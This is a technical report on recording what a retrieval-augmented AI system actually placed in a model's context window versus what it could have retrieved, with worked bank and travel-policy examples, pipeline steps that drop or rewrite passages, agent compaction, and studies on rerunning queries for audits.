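# Recording what an AI model was given to read, as opposed to what it could have retrieved

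## Retrieval-augmented systems and the records they can leave

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which software searches a collection of documents and places some of the results in the input of a language model, which then writes an answer from that input. It lets a general-purpose model use material that was not in its training data, such as a company's internal rules or a document that changed last week. For each answer, a log can record both the state of the collection, which determines what the system could have found, and the text that reached the model. The first is easy to mistake for the second because, in a simple system, every passage the model received is also in the collection.

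### From a document to an answer

Much of the work happens before anyone asks a question. Software cuts each document into chunks, passages short enough to search and insert one by one, and builds an index of them. In the standard design, as *ContextNest* (2026) describes it, an embedding model turns every chunk into a vector, a list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the component called the retriever returns the chunks whose vectors lie nearest. *An Auditable Symbolic-RAG-Generative AI Architecture for Goal-Oriented Conversation Orchestration* (2026) gives the rule as a formula. With A for the searchable collection and R for the result, it reads:

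R = TopK over d in A of sim(E(q), E(d))

Here q is the question, E is the embedding model, sim is a similarity score, and K is the number of results the operator has chosen to request. RAG does not require a particular search method. Other retrievers rank chunks by the words they share with the question (BM25 is the best-known formula of this kind), and some systems query an ordinary database.

The application then assembles a prompt, from which the model writes its answer. The prompt has to fit the context window, which is all the text a model can take into account in one call, including instructions, earlier conversation, retrieved passages and tool results. AI Engineer's *rag and knowledge* explains that ordinary RAG changes the model's input but not its parameters. Two people can therefore ask the same model the same question and get different answers because the search returned different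 passages. The model's version number, which most operators keep, cannot account for the answer on its own. In some systems the model can also start further searches, so a single answer may depend on several searches and model calls.

No part of a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system has to leave a record. *ContextNest* points out that RAG, as an abstraction, has no mechanism for showing which versions of which documents informed an output. Operators can add one, and many do record something, but they have to decide what to record.

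### What an outsider needs to establish

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) write in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that accountability requires identifiable actors, a body that can question them, the possibility of consequences, and records that make actions traceable. Their example is a retail bank that deploys an assistant for mortgage questions and connects it to internal product catalogues so the assistant can look up current rates and eligibility rules. A customer follows the assistant's guidance, but the underwriters later find the recommended product unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile, and the bank opens a review.

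The reviewers could use the audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose to find out which model version was live, which prompt templates and retrieval settings were in force, and who had approved them. The prototype stores hashes of requests and responses, which are short fingerprints that expose later tampering without revealing the content, and the design allows pointers to fuller internal logs under stricter access. The reviewers could therefore establish which system gave the advice, but they could establish which eligibility rule the model had in its input only if the fuller logs included the rule's text. Ojewale and colleagues concede that the bank would still have to analyse logs and interview staff to learn why this customer got this advice.

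Engineers face the same difficulty when they investigate a wrong answer. *Data Provenance for AI Systems* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a support ticket about one, where the log records the prompt, the completion and the response time but not the documents involved. The engineer re-runs the query and hopes for the same results, although the collection has changed since.

The record matters most to customers, regulators and courts, who, unlike an engineer on the product team, cannot even re-run the query. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) treats the auditor's independence as central and suggests that an audit by the product team should be called "evaluation" or "assurance" instead. He also warns against expecting too much of an audit, because it produces information that other people have to understand and act on. For a retrieval-augmented system, this gives a fairly modest requirement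 that someone other than the operator should be able to establish afterwards what an answer was based on.

A correct answer does not meet that requirement. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) tests automated workflows on five scenarios with a total of 13 institutional records, and scores the correctness of an action separately from the integrity of its provenance. This separation is sensible because an assistant can, by luck, quote the right interest rate from a withdrawn rate sheet, and a reviewer who sees only the answer cannot tell that the sheet had been withdrawn.

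### Five sets of passages

The phrase "what an answer rested on" is still too vague to define what a log should record. Five sets, all defined for the same answer, make it more precise.

| Set | Contents | Where one would look for it |
|---|---|---|
| A, available | Every chunk the system could have returned, given the collection, its version and the access rights at that moment | Availability provenance |
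| R, returned | The chunks that the retriever returned for the query | Retriever log |
| C, in context | The retrieved text that entered the context window | Retrieval provenance |
| Q, cited | The sources that the answer cites | The answer itself |
| U, influential | The passages in the window whose presence changed the answer | No log; analysts have to estimate it |

In the simplest system, the retriever can return only what is available, the application inserts only what the retriever returned, and the model can cite or use only what the application inserted. So C ⊆ R ⊆ A, with Q ⊆ C and U ⊆ C. Neither Q nor U is, in general, a subset of the other.

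Suppose the bank's assistant searches 4,000 chunks and the retriever returns five, p1 to p5. The application discards p3 as a near-duplicate and p5 for lack of space, and it replaces p4, a long passage on income requirements, with a two-line summary, p4\*. The answer cites p1 and p2. It would have been the same without p1, while p4\* supplied the income threshold that misled the customer. So R = {p1, p2, p3, p4, p5}, C = {p1, p2, p4\*}, Q = {p1, p2} and U = {p2, p4\*}. If p4 contained an exception for self-employed borrowers and the summary omitted it, the complaint depends on p4\*, which appears in no document the bank approved. Neither a complete archive of the 4,000 chunks nor a complete list of the five results would contain p4\*.

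A and R can differ greatly, depending on the search method. *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (Vohra, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports searches of a frozen collection of 286,270 Wikipedia passages. In 1,463 cases, a model had already selected the passage that the benchmark linked to the question, and that passage was in the collection. The researchers searched for it by its title and checked whether it appeared among the top five results. BM25 over the body text missed it in 389 cases (26.6%), while a combination of several methods with a final re-ranking step missed it in 14. The collection and the search title were the same for both methods, so a record of A would have been the same too.

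Between R and C lie the steps that drop, shorten or rewrite chunks. C remains a subset of R if chunks are only dropped, but not if they are rewritten, as p4\* is above. Rewriting is common enough. *LMLineage* (2026) lists tools that prune words from the context by a statistical criterion, and agent frameworks that summarise the entire context when it nears the size limit. C can also contain text that the latest search did not return, because a passage from an earlier search may still be in the window three turns later. The architecture behind the formula above avoids this by giving its retrieval component only the visitor's current message, without the dialogue history.

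Some systems distinguish what the model was given from what it could have retrieved. *Structure and Diversity Aware Context Bubble Construction for Enterprise Retrieval Augmented Systems* (2026) describes one that records every candidate chunk's score and the decisions about space and redundancy that admitted or excluded it. The system outputs this trace with the assembled context.

All of these containments assume a single unit of counting, but in practice people mix units. Administrators list documents, retrievers return identifiers of chunks, and models receive text. Someone may therefore say that "the document was in the context" when the model received three of its paragraphs but not the one that mattered. Alam (2026), in *What the Window Does Not Contain*, found this defect in his own benchmark, which pairs 470 questions with excerpts from financing documents. A human annotator had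 read each full document, while the models received only a window cut from it. In 34 of the 470 items, the quotation that supported the correct answer lay outside the window. For half of these, the window still contained every number needed to calculate the answer. For the other 17, the evidence was missing, although a document-level check would have passed them.

An answer can cite a source that appears nowhere in the log. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, studied about 14,000 answers that commercial search assistants gave in March and April 2025. They separate "hallucinated" citations, which are numbered references with no corresponding source in the search log, from "ungrounded" ones, which are web addresses that may well work but are missing from the log. Of the citations from OpenAI's GPT-4o models, 7% were ungrounded. The study leaves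 open whether the model cited these pages from its training or did receive them, but the provider had trimmed the log. In the first case Q includes pages outside C, while in the second Q is still within C and the log is incomplete. The published logs don't show which explanation is right, which is a good reason to ask how a log was produced before blaming the model for a mismatch.

On Q and U, *ProvenAI* (2026) observes that a system may retrieve only authentic documents, cite only passages it retrieved, and still produce answers shaped by uncited passages. Conversely, a citation may be attached to a claim the model would have made anyway, since models in the experiments of *Cited but Unused* (2026) often produced a value without being given any passage.

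### Names for the records

Availability provenance records A: the collection, its version and the access rights at the time. A retriever log records R, what the search step returned before later steps processed it. Retrieval provenance records C, the retrieved text that entered the context window for a given model call, and a context record is the log entry that stores this provenance. By these definitions, even a detailed list of chunk identifiers with similarity scores is only a retriever log.

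This report has to stipulate these meanings because usage is unsettled. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, report that practitioners use "retrieval provenance" for the chunks retrieved, the documents they came from, their similarity scores and the access filter that applied. All of these exist as soon as the search finishes, before there is a prompt, so the definition describes R. The book also calls for including the retrieved context in a wider record of each response, but does not make it part of the term. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, defines retrieval provenance and citation logging as a single mechanism with three parts: the documents retrieved, the content from each document that the platform passed to the model, and the citations that the model produced. These correspond to R, C and Q, respectively.

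In the bank's case, a log that met the definition in Darapaneni and colleagues would list p1 to p5 with their scores, but it would not show that p3 and p5 never reached the model or that p4 arrived as a summary. Ansari's definition would require the log to contain p4\* word for word. An operator keeping either log could truthfully tell a regulator that it keeps retrieval provenance.

Other sources leave the distinction between R and C unclear or draw it without naming it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, lists the "retrieval set" among the things to record for each output, which could mean either R or C, and notes that no standard schema exists. tianpan.co distinguishes the documents the search returned, the chunks placed in the context window and the passage the model relied on, which correspond to R, C and U. A vendor's blog post, ArkForge's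 *RAG Decisions Without Retrieval Proof*, separates the indexed document, the retrieval log and the verbatim text in the window, and argues that only the last is evidence of what the model received. The distinction holds even though the vendor has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

"Availability provenance" and "retrieval provenance" are not an established pair of terms. The word "provenance" has a broad sense. *Representing provenance and track changes of cultural heritage metadata in RDF* (2023) quotes a 2010 working definition that covers any record of the entities and processes that produced, delivered or otherwise influenced a resource. That definition includes all five sets. In research on language models, the term mostly concerns training data, as it does throughout *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications.

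The closest established pair of terms comes from the study of scientific workflows. *Towards dimensions and granularity in a unified workflow and data provenance framework* (2025) distinguishes prospective provenance, which captures the structure and static context of a workflow, from retrospective provenance, which preserves what a particular execution accessed or generated. Availability provenance is closer to prospective provenance, although it describes the state of a collection at one moment more than the design of a procedure. But a retriever log and a context record are both retrospective, since each concerns a particular run, so these terms cannot distinguish R from C, and the bank's case depends on that distinction.

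## From the index to the context window: where documents drop out or change

Software can remove, rewrite or rearrange text at about ten points between the collection and the model's input. Few systems have all ten, and their order varies. Suppose a company's staff assistant answers questions about internal rules from an index of 40,000 chunks. An employee who is allowed to read 31,000 of them asks how much she can spend on a hotel. The search returns 50 chunks, a reranking step keeps 8, and a budget of 2,000 tokens (word fragments) leaves room for 5 chunks of 400 tokens each. The current travel policy, which allows 120 euros a night, ranks sixth, so the budget cuts it. The superseded policy, which allowed 150 euros, ranks second and stays, so the assistant answers that the limit is 150 euros.

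The table follows this question through the pipeline. A log taken at any row also leaves out whatever the later rows do.

| Step | Goes in | Comes out | What a log of the output leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access filter | 40,000 chunks and the employee's identity | 31,000 chunks | The 9,000 hidden chunks and the rule that hid them |
| Approximate nearest-neighbour search | 31,000 chunks and the question | 50 chunks with scores | Closer chunks that the search never examined |
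| Score threshold | 50 chunks | 50 chunks (all pass) | Any rejected chunks, and the cut-off |
| Reranking | 50 chunks | 8 chunks in a new order | The other 42, and the earlier ranks |
| Removal of duplicates | 8 chunks | 8 chunks (no exact copies) | Differences between a chunk and its discarded twin |
| Token budget | 8 chunks | 5 chunks, 2,000 tokens | The chunks ranked sixth to eighth |
| Compression or summarising | 5 chunks | 5 chunks, unchanged here | The original wording, where it changed |
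| Ordering | 5 chunks | 5 chunks, most relevant first | The relevance ranking, if the order is by date |
| Insertion into the prompt template | 5 chunks, question, instructions | One continuous text | Chunk identifiers, dates and scores |
| Truncation by the model server | The prompt | The context window, here the same text | Anything the server removed |

### From 40,000 chunks to 50

Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service, stores a copy of each document's permissions in the index alongside its text. When a query arrives, the service looks up the user's group memberships and adds a filter based on those and the user's identity, according to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search*. The document permissions it checks date from when the document was last indexed, so they may lag behind those in the document store. What a user could have found therefore depends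 on the permissions in the index, and also on the software version. Two preview versions from 2025 returned every document to an application that used a service key and sent no user token. Since November 2025, the same request returns only documents that everyone may read. A record of what the user could have retrieved therefore needs to include the filtering rule as well as the list of documents.

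The filter also has to cover every route by which text can enter. *post-graph-rag* (Rajah, 2026) describes an engine that finds entities matching a question and then follows links from them to related facts. If developers filter only the starting entities, following a single link can bring in facts from a workspace the user isn't allowed to see. These facts reach the model's input with nothing to distinguish them from permitted ones, so C then contains text from outside A.

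Developers also choose when the filter runs, which affects how many results come back. Microsoft's *Add a filter to a vector query in Azure AI Search* describes a mode that finds the nearest chunks in the whole index and then removes those that fail the filter. If readable chunks were spread evenly through the invented company's index, the employee, who may read 77.5% of it, would get about 39 results instead of 50. A contractor who may read 400 of the 40,000 chunks would get none about three times in five. Microsoft recommends filtering during the search instead, which returns the requested number of results if they exist, but in a test on a billion vectors this was about seven times slower when fewer than 10% of the documents passed the filter. OpenSearch's *Filtering vector search results* also warns that filtering after the search may leave far fewer results than requested.

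The search itself can miss chunks that the filter let through. Exact search compares the question's vector with every vector in the index, which takes too long for large collections, so production systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which skips most of the vectors. *RAG-Stack* (2026) explains a common method called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), in which the index links vectors into a graph and the search follows the links towards vectors closer to the question's. A setting controls how many candidates the search examines, and a higher value finds more of the true nearest neighbours but takes longer.

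The losses can appear in indexes of ordinary size. *Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* (2026) describes an index that grew from about 20,000 passages to about 73,000, a range that includes the invented company's 40,000. With the search setting at its default of 100, the top-five hit rate fell from 1.000 to 0.950. Raising the setting to 500 brought the rate back up to 0.990.

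A search with high average recall (the share of true nearest neighbours found) can still do poorly on an individual question. According to *Distribution-Aware Exploration for Adaptive HNSW Search* (2025), many queries have recall well above or below the average, and measuring it for a live query would require computing the exact answer too. A retriever log lists the 50 chunks the search found but does not record any closer chunk it missed.

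Such misses often do no harm. In *ANN Search* (2026), a language model answered questions from passages in which near misses replaced some of the exact nearest neighbours. Settings with recall too low by the usual standard could still produce answers as good as those from exact search. This is reassuring for questions that many passages can answer, but less so for the hotel limit, where the most likely substitute for the current policy is the old one.

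Some applications then discard chunks that score below a threshold. *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026) tests a conversation-memory system that keeps turns scoring above 0.5, plus ten chosen by vector similarity, and often cannot fill its twenty slots. Derehag, Calva and Ghiurau (2026), in *SmartSearch*, also test a relative threshold:

τ = α · max over d of CE(q, d)

Here CE(q, d) is the score that a reranking model gives passage d for question q, and α is a fraction between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.5 and the travel policy scores 0.40. If the best passage scores 0.70, the threshold is 0.35 and the policy is kept. If someone adds a document that scores 0.90, the threshold rises to 0.45 and the policy drops out, although neither its text nor its score has changed. Someone reading a log that contains only the chunks that were kept cannot tell why the policy dropped out.

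### From 50 chunks to five

A reranker is a model that scores the question and a chunk together, which is slower than comparing two ready-made vectors but usually more accurate. In experiments by Derehag and colleagues on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, the search found 98.6% of the evidence needed for the answers, so a retriever log would have included nearly all of it with or without reranking. Without reranking, only 22.5% of the evidence survived the cut to the token budget, because the first relevant passage ranked, on average, 195th among 431 candidates. Reranking moved it to 8th.

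The order matters most when the application keeps few chunks. In *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?*, reranking 30 candidates from LoCoMo raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points over plain similarity search when the system kept three, but by only 1.5 points when it kept twenty. The twenty-chunk system also applied the 0.5 threshold, so unfilled slots may explain part of the difference.

Rerankers score relevance, and a lapsed policy can be as relevant to a question as the one in force. If an employee asks about hotels, the old travel policy might well outrank the new one because it says "hotel" and the new one says "accommodation". Unless the text mentions that the policy has lapsed, or the developers add a rule about dates, the reranker has no basis for ranking the current version higher.

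The invented assistant removes only exact duplicates, so both travel policies remain among the eight. A looser rule might have treated them as duplicates, since they could differ in little more than a number and a date, and kept only the outdated one because it ranked higher. A log taken afterwards would then list one travel policy, and an investigator would have no reason to look for another.

The token budget then removes the current policy. What fits depends on how the software applies the budget, not only on its size. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) describes one packing rule, used in an experiment with a 5,000-token limit. The software goes down the ranked list, adding complete entries, and stops at the first that does not fit, even if a shorter entry further down would. It leaves the remaining space empty and does not mark the omission. If the top entry alone exceeds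 the limit, the software keeps its first 5,000 tokens.

Under that rule, headings and separators count toward the budget. If the invented company did the same, with a ten-token heading on each chunk, five chunks would need 2,050 tokens and only four would fit. The budget's unit also matters. Derehag and colleagues set a budget of 2,000 words, which averaged 3,141 tokens. That would fit seven of the company's chunks, including the current policy at rank six. An investigator who knows only that "the limit was 2,000" cannot work out what the model received.

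Cutting text can still improve accuracy. *CoRA-Bench* (2026) compares ways of selecting text within a token budget. On BABILong, a benchmark that hides relevant facts in long filler text, accuracy was 31.13% with the full text and 46.20% with passages selected by BM25 within a 32,000-token budget. But no selection method was best on every benchmark. On NoLiMa, where questions share few words with the passages that answer them, BM25 kept 46.7% of the needed passages at 64,000 tokens, while vector search kept 90.8%.

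### From five chunks to the model's input

Compression can change the text without changing the list of sources, as with the bank's summarised passage on income requirements. In the hotel example, the old policy might contain the sentence "This policy lapses on 31 March". A compressor that keeps only sentences about hotel prices would delete it. Pruning is not generally harmful. In *CoRA-Bench*, the pruning method Provence scored 48.13% on BABILong, slightly above BM25 at the same budget, although the difference is small enough to be chance. But a good average score does not guarantee that pruning will keep a particular sentence.

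Ordering normally removes nothing, but if it happens before the budget is applied, it can determine which chunks are cut. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* orders entries by date for one of its datasets and by relevance for two others. In one of its experiments, the software then trims the end of any context that is too long. If the staff assistant sorted its eight chunks from oldest to newest before applying the budget this way, it would cut the newest first. Even when nothing is cut, order can affect how a model uses its input, so a context record that stores chunks as an unordered set is incomplete.

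When the application inserts the chunks into its prompt template, it may discard everything except their text. According to tianpan.co's *Data Lineage for AI Systems*, applications typically join the text into one string and drop the document identifiers, scores and timestamps that the database returned with each chunk. If the invented company stores each policy's period of validity in a separate database field and its application drops metadata this way, the model receives "up to 150 euros a night" with no date and cannot tell that the rule has lapsed. The same post suggests wrapping each chunk in a label with its document identifier, so that the prompt still shows where the chunk came from.

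Rajah's experiments suggest that dates are especially worth keeping. The engine in *post-graph-rag* can label each fact with the period when it was true. On the questions about time in LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, the system scored 0.881 with those periods in the prompt and 0.496 without them. Both runs used the same stored facts, so the search index cannot explain the gap. These are single runs of one system, but the difference is large, and a list of retrieved identifiers would not reveal it.

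Finally, the application sends the prompt to the server that runs the model. If the prompt is too long, some servers reject it and others shorten it. A log taken just before sending is usually the best record an operator can get, and for a short single question like the employee's, it will normally match what the model received. In long conversations it may not, because providers now offer several features that change the input after it is sent.

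### The current policy in three records

Availability provenance for the employee's question would list the current travel policy as indexed and within the employee's access rights. The retriever log would list it among the 50 search results. The context record would contain the five chunks that the application supplied to the model, which included the old policy with its limit of 150 euros but not the current policy.

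All three records are accurate, and the model answered correctly from the text it received. But a manager who had only the first record might conclude that the assistant had ignored a rule available to it, and the rank and score in the retriever log would seem to confirm this. A log taken after reranking could mislead even more, because a shortlist of eight looks very much like a list of what the model was given.

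The diagnosis also changes which remedy is appropriate. A different model would probably give the same answer from the same five chunks. Raising the budget to 2,400 tokens would include the current policy but also keep the old one, so the model would receive two conflicting figures, 120 and 150 euros. Removing the superseded policy from the index would fix the cause.

### Agents that search repeatedly

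An agent is a system in which the model decides when to search or use other tools. The application calls the model again after each round of results, and the context window may differ at every call, so a record of one search, or even of the whole conversation, does not establish what was in the context window when the model wrote a particular sentence.

Sometimes tool results never enter the context window. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a feature that lets Claude models write code to call tools and process the results, so that only the code's final output enters the window. In Anthropic's example, a script checks thousands of expense line items for 20 employees and returns only the names of those who exceeded their budgets. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes versions of the tool in which Claude by default filters search results with code before they reach the window.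 On two web research benchmarks, Anthropic found that adding programmatic calls to basic search tools improved performance by an average of 11% and reduced input tokens by 24%.

This can mislead anyone who logs the application's messages. When Claude's code calls a tool that the application runs, the application sends the result back in the same kind of message as for a direct call. The message history then contains the full result, although the model received only what the code printed. Suppose the staff assistant's code fetched all eight chunks and printed the first line containing "euros a night". The history would contain both travel policies in full, but the model would have received only the line with 150 euros. Anthropic's interface marks each tool call with its caller, so anyone who logs this field can separate results the model received directly from those that went to its code.

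Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, which discusses a standard for connecting models to tools, presents it as a privacy benefit that personal data can pass through a workflow without entering the model's context. A system may therefore have processed a document, and even acted on it, without the model receiving its text.

Text that did enter the window may be gone a few calls later. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes tool-result clearing, in which the server removes old results once the prompt exceeds a threshold, by default 100,000 tokens. It keeps the three most recent tool uses with their results and replaces each older result with a placeholder. The server does this before the prompt reaches the model, and the application keeps the unedited history.

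Suppose the employee disputes the 150 euros. The assistant runs a narrower search, finds the current policy, and corrects itself to 120. It then makes eleven more tool calls to compare trains and hotels, and the prompt passes 100,000 tokens. The server clears the oldest ten of the 13 tool results, including both policy searches. When the model drafts the booking request, its window still contains its earlier sentence about 120 euros, but not the policy or any conditions that sentence left out. The application's history still contains the policy. The server reports how many results it cleared and how many tokens they took up, but not which results they were. An operator who has the full history and the settings can probably work that out, because the server clears the oldest first.

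Summaries go further, because they replace the original text with new text. Anthropic and OpenAI call this compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes how Claude writes a summary on the server to replace the older turns of a conversation. The application can request the summary, or the server can produce it automatically when the conversation reaches a set length. Recent turns can stay word for word. If the conversation grows long again, another compaction summarises text that already begins with a summary.

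Whether the current policy survives depends on what the summarising model considers useful. The default instruction, given in Anthropic's *Compaction*, an earlier page on the automatic version, is to include anything helpful to continuing the task, such as its state, next steps and what the model has learned. It does not require document identifiers or versions, though developers can substitute their own instruction. A summary might reduce the policy to "hotel limit confirmed as 120 euros", which is correct but no longer traceable to a document. It might also keep the 150 euros from the first answer and omit the correction. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of systems with lasting memory, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that a summary can lose the exact date or identifier that a later action needs and still score well on general tests of recall. Anthropic also says that the version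 of compaction that runs in the developer's own software is a poor fit for tasks that need precise recall of early details.

Automatic compaction can happen in the middle of a response. According to OpenAI, if the context crosses the threshold while the model is generating, the server compacts it, prunes the earlier material and lets the model continue. The beginning and end of one response may therefore come from different contexts, and a record with one entry per request would cover only one of them. OpenAI returns the compacted material as an encrypted item, so the operator can store it but cannot inspect it.

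A gateway, software that passes requests from applications to different model providers, can make similar changes. LiteLLM's documentation page *Claude Code* describes one that can itself clear old tool results, or have a separate model summarise the history and insert the summary at the start of the prompt. An application behind this gateway could keep an exact copy of every prompt it sent and still not have the prompt the model received.

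## What can and cannot be inferred from a list of available documents

Blount, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Observed vs. Possible Provenance*, distinguish two ways of accounting for how a system reached its present state. Observed provenance comes from recording events, either as they happen or from logs afterwards. For possible provenance, an analyst who knows only how the system started and ended uses its rules to work out every sequence of steps that could have led from one state to the other. Blount and colleagues propose possible provenance for organisations that cannot log everything, such as one that has last week's copy of a database and today's but no audit log connecting them.

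A reviewer who has only a list of the available documents and the assistant's answer knows what the model could have retrieved and what it wrote, but has no record of the text it was given to read.

### A game with 27 possible histories

Blount and colleagues use Connect Four as their worked example. In this game, two players drop coloured discs into a vertical grid, and each disc falls to the lowest empty space in its column. Their grid is 3 by 3, so nobody can get the four in a row needed to win, but the moves work as usual. They simulate a random game until all nine spaces are full, then keep only the empty grid and the full one. A logic program containing the rules finds every legal route from one to the other. The resulting graph has 34 nodes for board positions and 46 edges for moves. It contains 27 paths from start to end, only one of which is the game that took place.

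If the rules are complete, the real game must be among the 27, and any position that lies on all 27 paths must have occurred. When the researchers add one known position from the middle of the game, they can rule out every path that avoids it, which removes much of the graph. They point out that some positions would remove far more than others, so an organisation that can record only one step should choose it carefully.

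They also say the method is unsuitable for investigating intrusions, because intruders break the rules it relies on. Similarly, a reviewer who suspects that an access filter failed cannot test that suspicion with an inference that assumes the filter worked.

### Counting the possible contexts

In the travel-policy example, the model received five chunks. There are n! / (k! (n − k)!) ways to choose k chunks from n candidates, so the reviewer's uncertainty depends on which list of candidates they have.

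| List the reviewer has | Candidates | Possible sets of five |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks the employee was allowed to read | 31,000 | about 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Search results | 50 | 2,118,760 |
| Shortlist after reranking | 8 | 56 |
| Context record | 5 | 1 |

Even with only 56 possible sets, the reviewer cannot tell whether the model made a mistake or retrieval failed. Of those sets, 20 contain both travel policies, 15 only the old one, 15 only the current one, and 6 neither. The answer of 150 euros suggests that the old policy was in the context, which leaves 35 sets. In 20 of them the model also had the current policy and failed to apply it, and in the other 15 it received only the old one.

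The 56 sets are not equally likely, and a reviewer who knows the ranks, the length of each chunk and the packing rule can work out the only set that fits. This is possible provenance at its best. But the reviewer has to know each rule as it stood on that day, including whether the budget counted words or tokens. The figure of 56 is also too low because it treats a context as an unordered collection of unaltered chunks. If order matters, there are 6,720 possibilities. If the software can summarise or prune, counting chunks no longer covers the possibilities, since the model may have received sentences that appear in no document.

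A list of available documents shows which documents the model was given only when they all fit in the context window and the application always inserts all of them. An assistant for a three-page handbook could work this way. Most operators add a retriever because their collection does not fit.

### Running the query again

An auditor might rerun the query instead of inferring what the model read. Whether this returns the original passages depends on what has changed since then, and researchers have measured several of the possible changes.

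The most common change is the addition of documents. Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, built indexes of about 7,920 documents, ran 100 queries and kept the top 50 results for each. They then added about 1,980 documents and ran the queries again. With all three types of approximate index tested, about 80% of the original results were still in the top 50. With HNSW, that share ranged from 64% to 92% across queries. The remaining original results kept exactly the same relative order, so the new documents had only displaced results from the end of the list. An auditor who knows when each document was added could therefore undo much of this change by excluding the later ones, but could not undo deletions or overwritten versions that way.

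Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, tested a much larger change. They took a frozen index of web pages divided into seven parts and let the same retriever search first one part, then all seven. Across 400 questions, the two lists of eight documents shared an average of 1.19. The lists had no documents in common for more than a quarter of the questions, and they never contained the same eight. Few company collections grow sevenfold between an answer and a complaint, so these figures are best read as an extreme case. When the collection stayed the same, a second pass returned identical documents and text for every question.

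The experiment also compared the answers. A model answered each question twice with each version of the collection, and a second model judged which answers meant the same. Answers from the same version agreed 89.1% of the time, and answers from different versions agreed 78.9% of the time, even though different versions never supplied the same set of passages. The generating model probably knew many of the answers already, since it scored slightly higher without retrieval. An auditor who reruns a query and gets the original answer therefore learns very little about whether the model received the original text.

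Replacing the embedding model has a large effect on search results even when the documents stay the same. Wang and colleagues ran exact searches over 5,000 documents with three embedding models and found that any two models shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results. An operator who rents an embedding model may not control when it changes. *ExecRetrieval* (2026), a benchmark for searching computer code, warns that vectors from such services are not permanently reproducible after a provider's update, and publishes its saved vectors for that reason. An audit would need the question's vector from the same model as well as the document vectors, so the log would have to include both.

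### Does approximate search give the same result twice?

The published measurements seem to conflict on whether repeated searches return the same results. *ContextNest* describes an experiment in which researchers ran 50 queries 20 times each over 1,060 documents and compared the top three results. Vector search with an HNSW index gave varying results for 40 of the 50 queries. Jaccard similarity (the number of documents two lists share divided by the number that appear in either) averaged 0.611. BM25 results never varied. But Wang and colleagues built an HNSW index five times, queried it each time, and got identical results.

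Wang and colleagues rebuilt their index from the same stored vectors with fixed random seeds. The *ContextNest* team rebuilt theirs every five repetitions with the documents in a shuffled order, and limited the search to 4 candidates. They call these settings realistic for production, which is debatable because the software catalogue described earlier had a default of 100. Their comparison also included their own product. The index was most of what varied in their experiment, since an HNSW search normally takes the same route when it is repeated on an unchanged graph.

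Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, separates the causes in more detail. The test collection had 4,977 chunks from US Food and Drug Administration documents. The table shows how many of the 33 queries kept the same top six results in the same order. Elasticsearch is a search engine, hnswlib is a widely used HNSW library, and a shard is one part of a divided index.

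| What happened to the index | hnswlib | Elasticsearch, vector search | Elasticsearch, BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt in the same order | 33 | 30 | 33 |
| Rebuilt in reverse order | 5 | 26 | 33 |
| One document added, then deleted | 33 | 30 | 32 |
| Divided into three shards | not tested | 27 | 3 |

The low figure of 5 comes from hnswlib's default setting, which examines 10 candidates. With 100 or more candidates, every rebuild gave the same results as exact search, though an index of this size is an easy case. The bottom right-hand figure is more surprising because keyword search is usually considered predictable. The likely cause is that each shard calculates how rare a word is from only its own documents. *Repeatability Corner Cases in Document Ranking* (2018) explains that keyword results can also vary when several threads build an index at once, because documents receive different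 internal numbers each time, so those with tied scores may come out in a different order.

An auditor should keep the index as built, as well as the documents that went into it. If production used approximate search, rerunning a query with exact search is no substitute, because it shows what the search should have found, which may differ from what it did find. *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases* (2026) tested indexes tuned to find 99% of true nearest neighbours on average, and reports that summaries of the tags on their results still differed from summaries of the exact search results for up to 27% of queries.

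### Web searches and agents

Nobody outside the company that runs a public search engine can save a copy of its index. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training models for web research, describes sending 100 queries to Google twice. The results differed noticeably when the two calls were nearly simultaneous, and differed more when they were a week apart. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) gives two reasons why results from Tavily, a commercial search service, also vary: web pages change, and the provider can update its ranking software without notice.

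Agents add a further difficulty because the model writes the search queries, so the same question can lead to different searches. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) examines a company system that decides what to search for and how often. To account for this variation, the researchers ran each of 739 questions ten times and treated the ten runs as one observation. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) gave a commercial research agent the same prompt ten times. The median Jaccard similarity between the web addresses cited in any two reports was just over 0.01, which is about what two reports with 50 links each would score if they shared one link. The pages the agent received may have overlapped more than the pages it cited, but with so little in common, nobody could use one run to reconstruct what the agent read in another.

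### When a rerun does work

Suzuki's pipeline shows that a complete rerun is possible. It processes 337 public documents about blood glucose meters and assesses 776 combinations of a device and a requirement, using six retrieved chunks for each. Suzuki reran it after interruptions, with the documents in other orders, under heavier load, on a second machine and on a later day. Every stage produced identical bytes, including the retrieved passages and the prompts. The pipeline uses exact search, which adds little computation because it covers only the documents for the device in question. Suzuki works for the company that sells the pipeline, and nobody outside the company has repeated the test.

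The result holds for one model of graphics processor. On a different processor model, with the same software and settings, the retrieved passages and prompts changed for 126 of the 776 assessments. The vectors differed slightly for every document, and the text the software read from some scanned pages also differed slightly.

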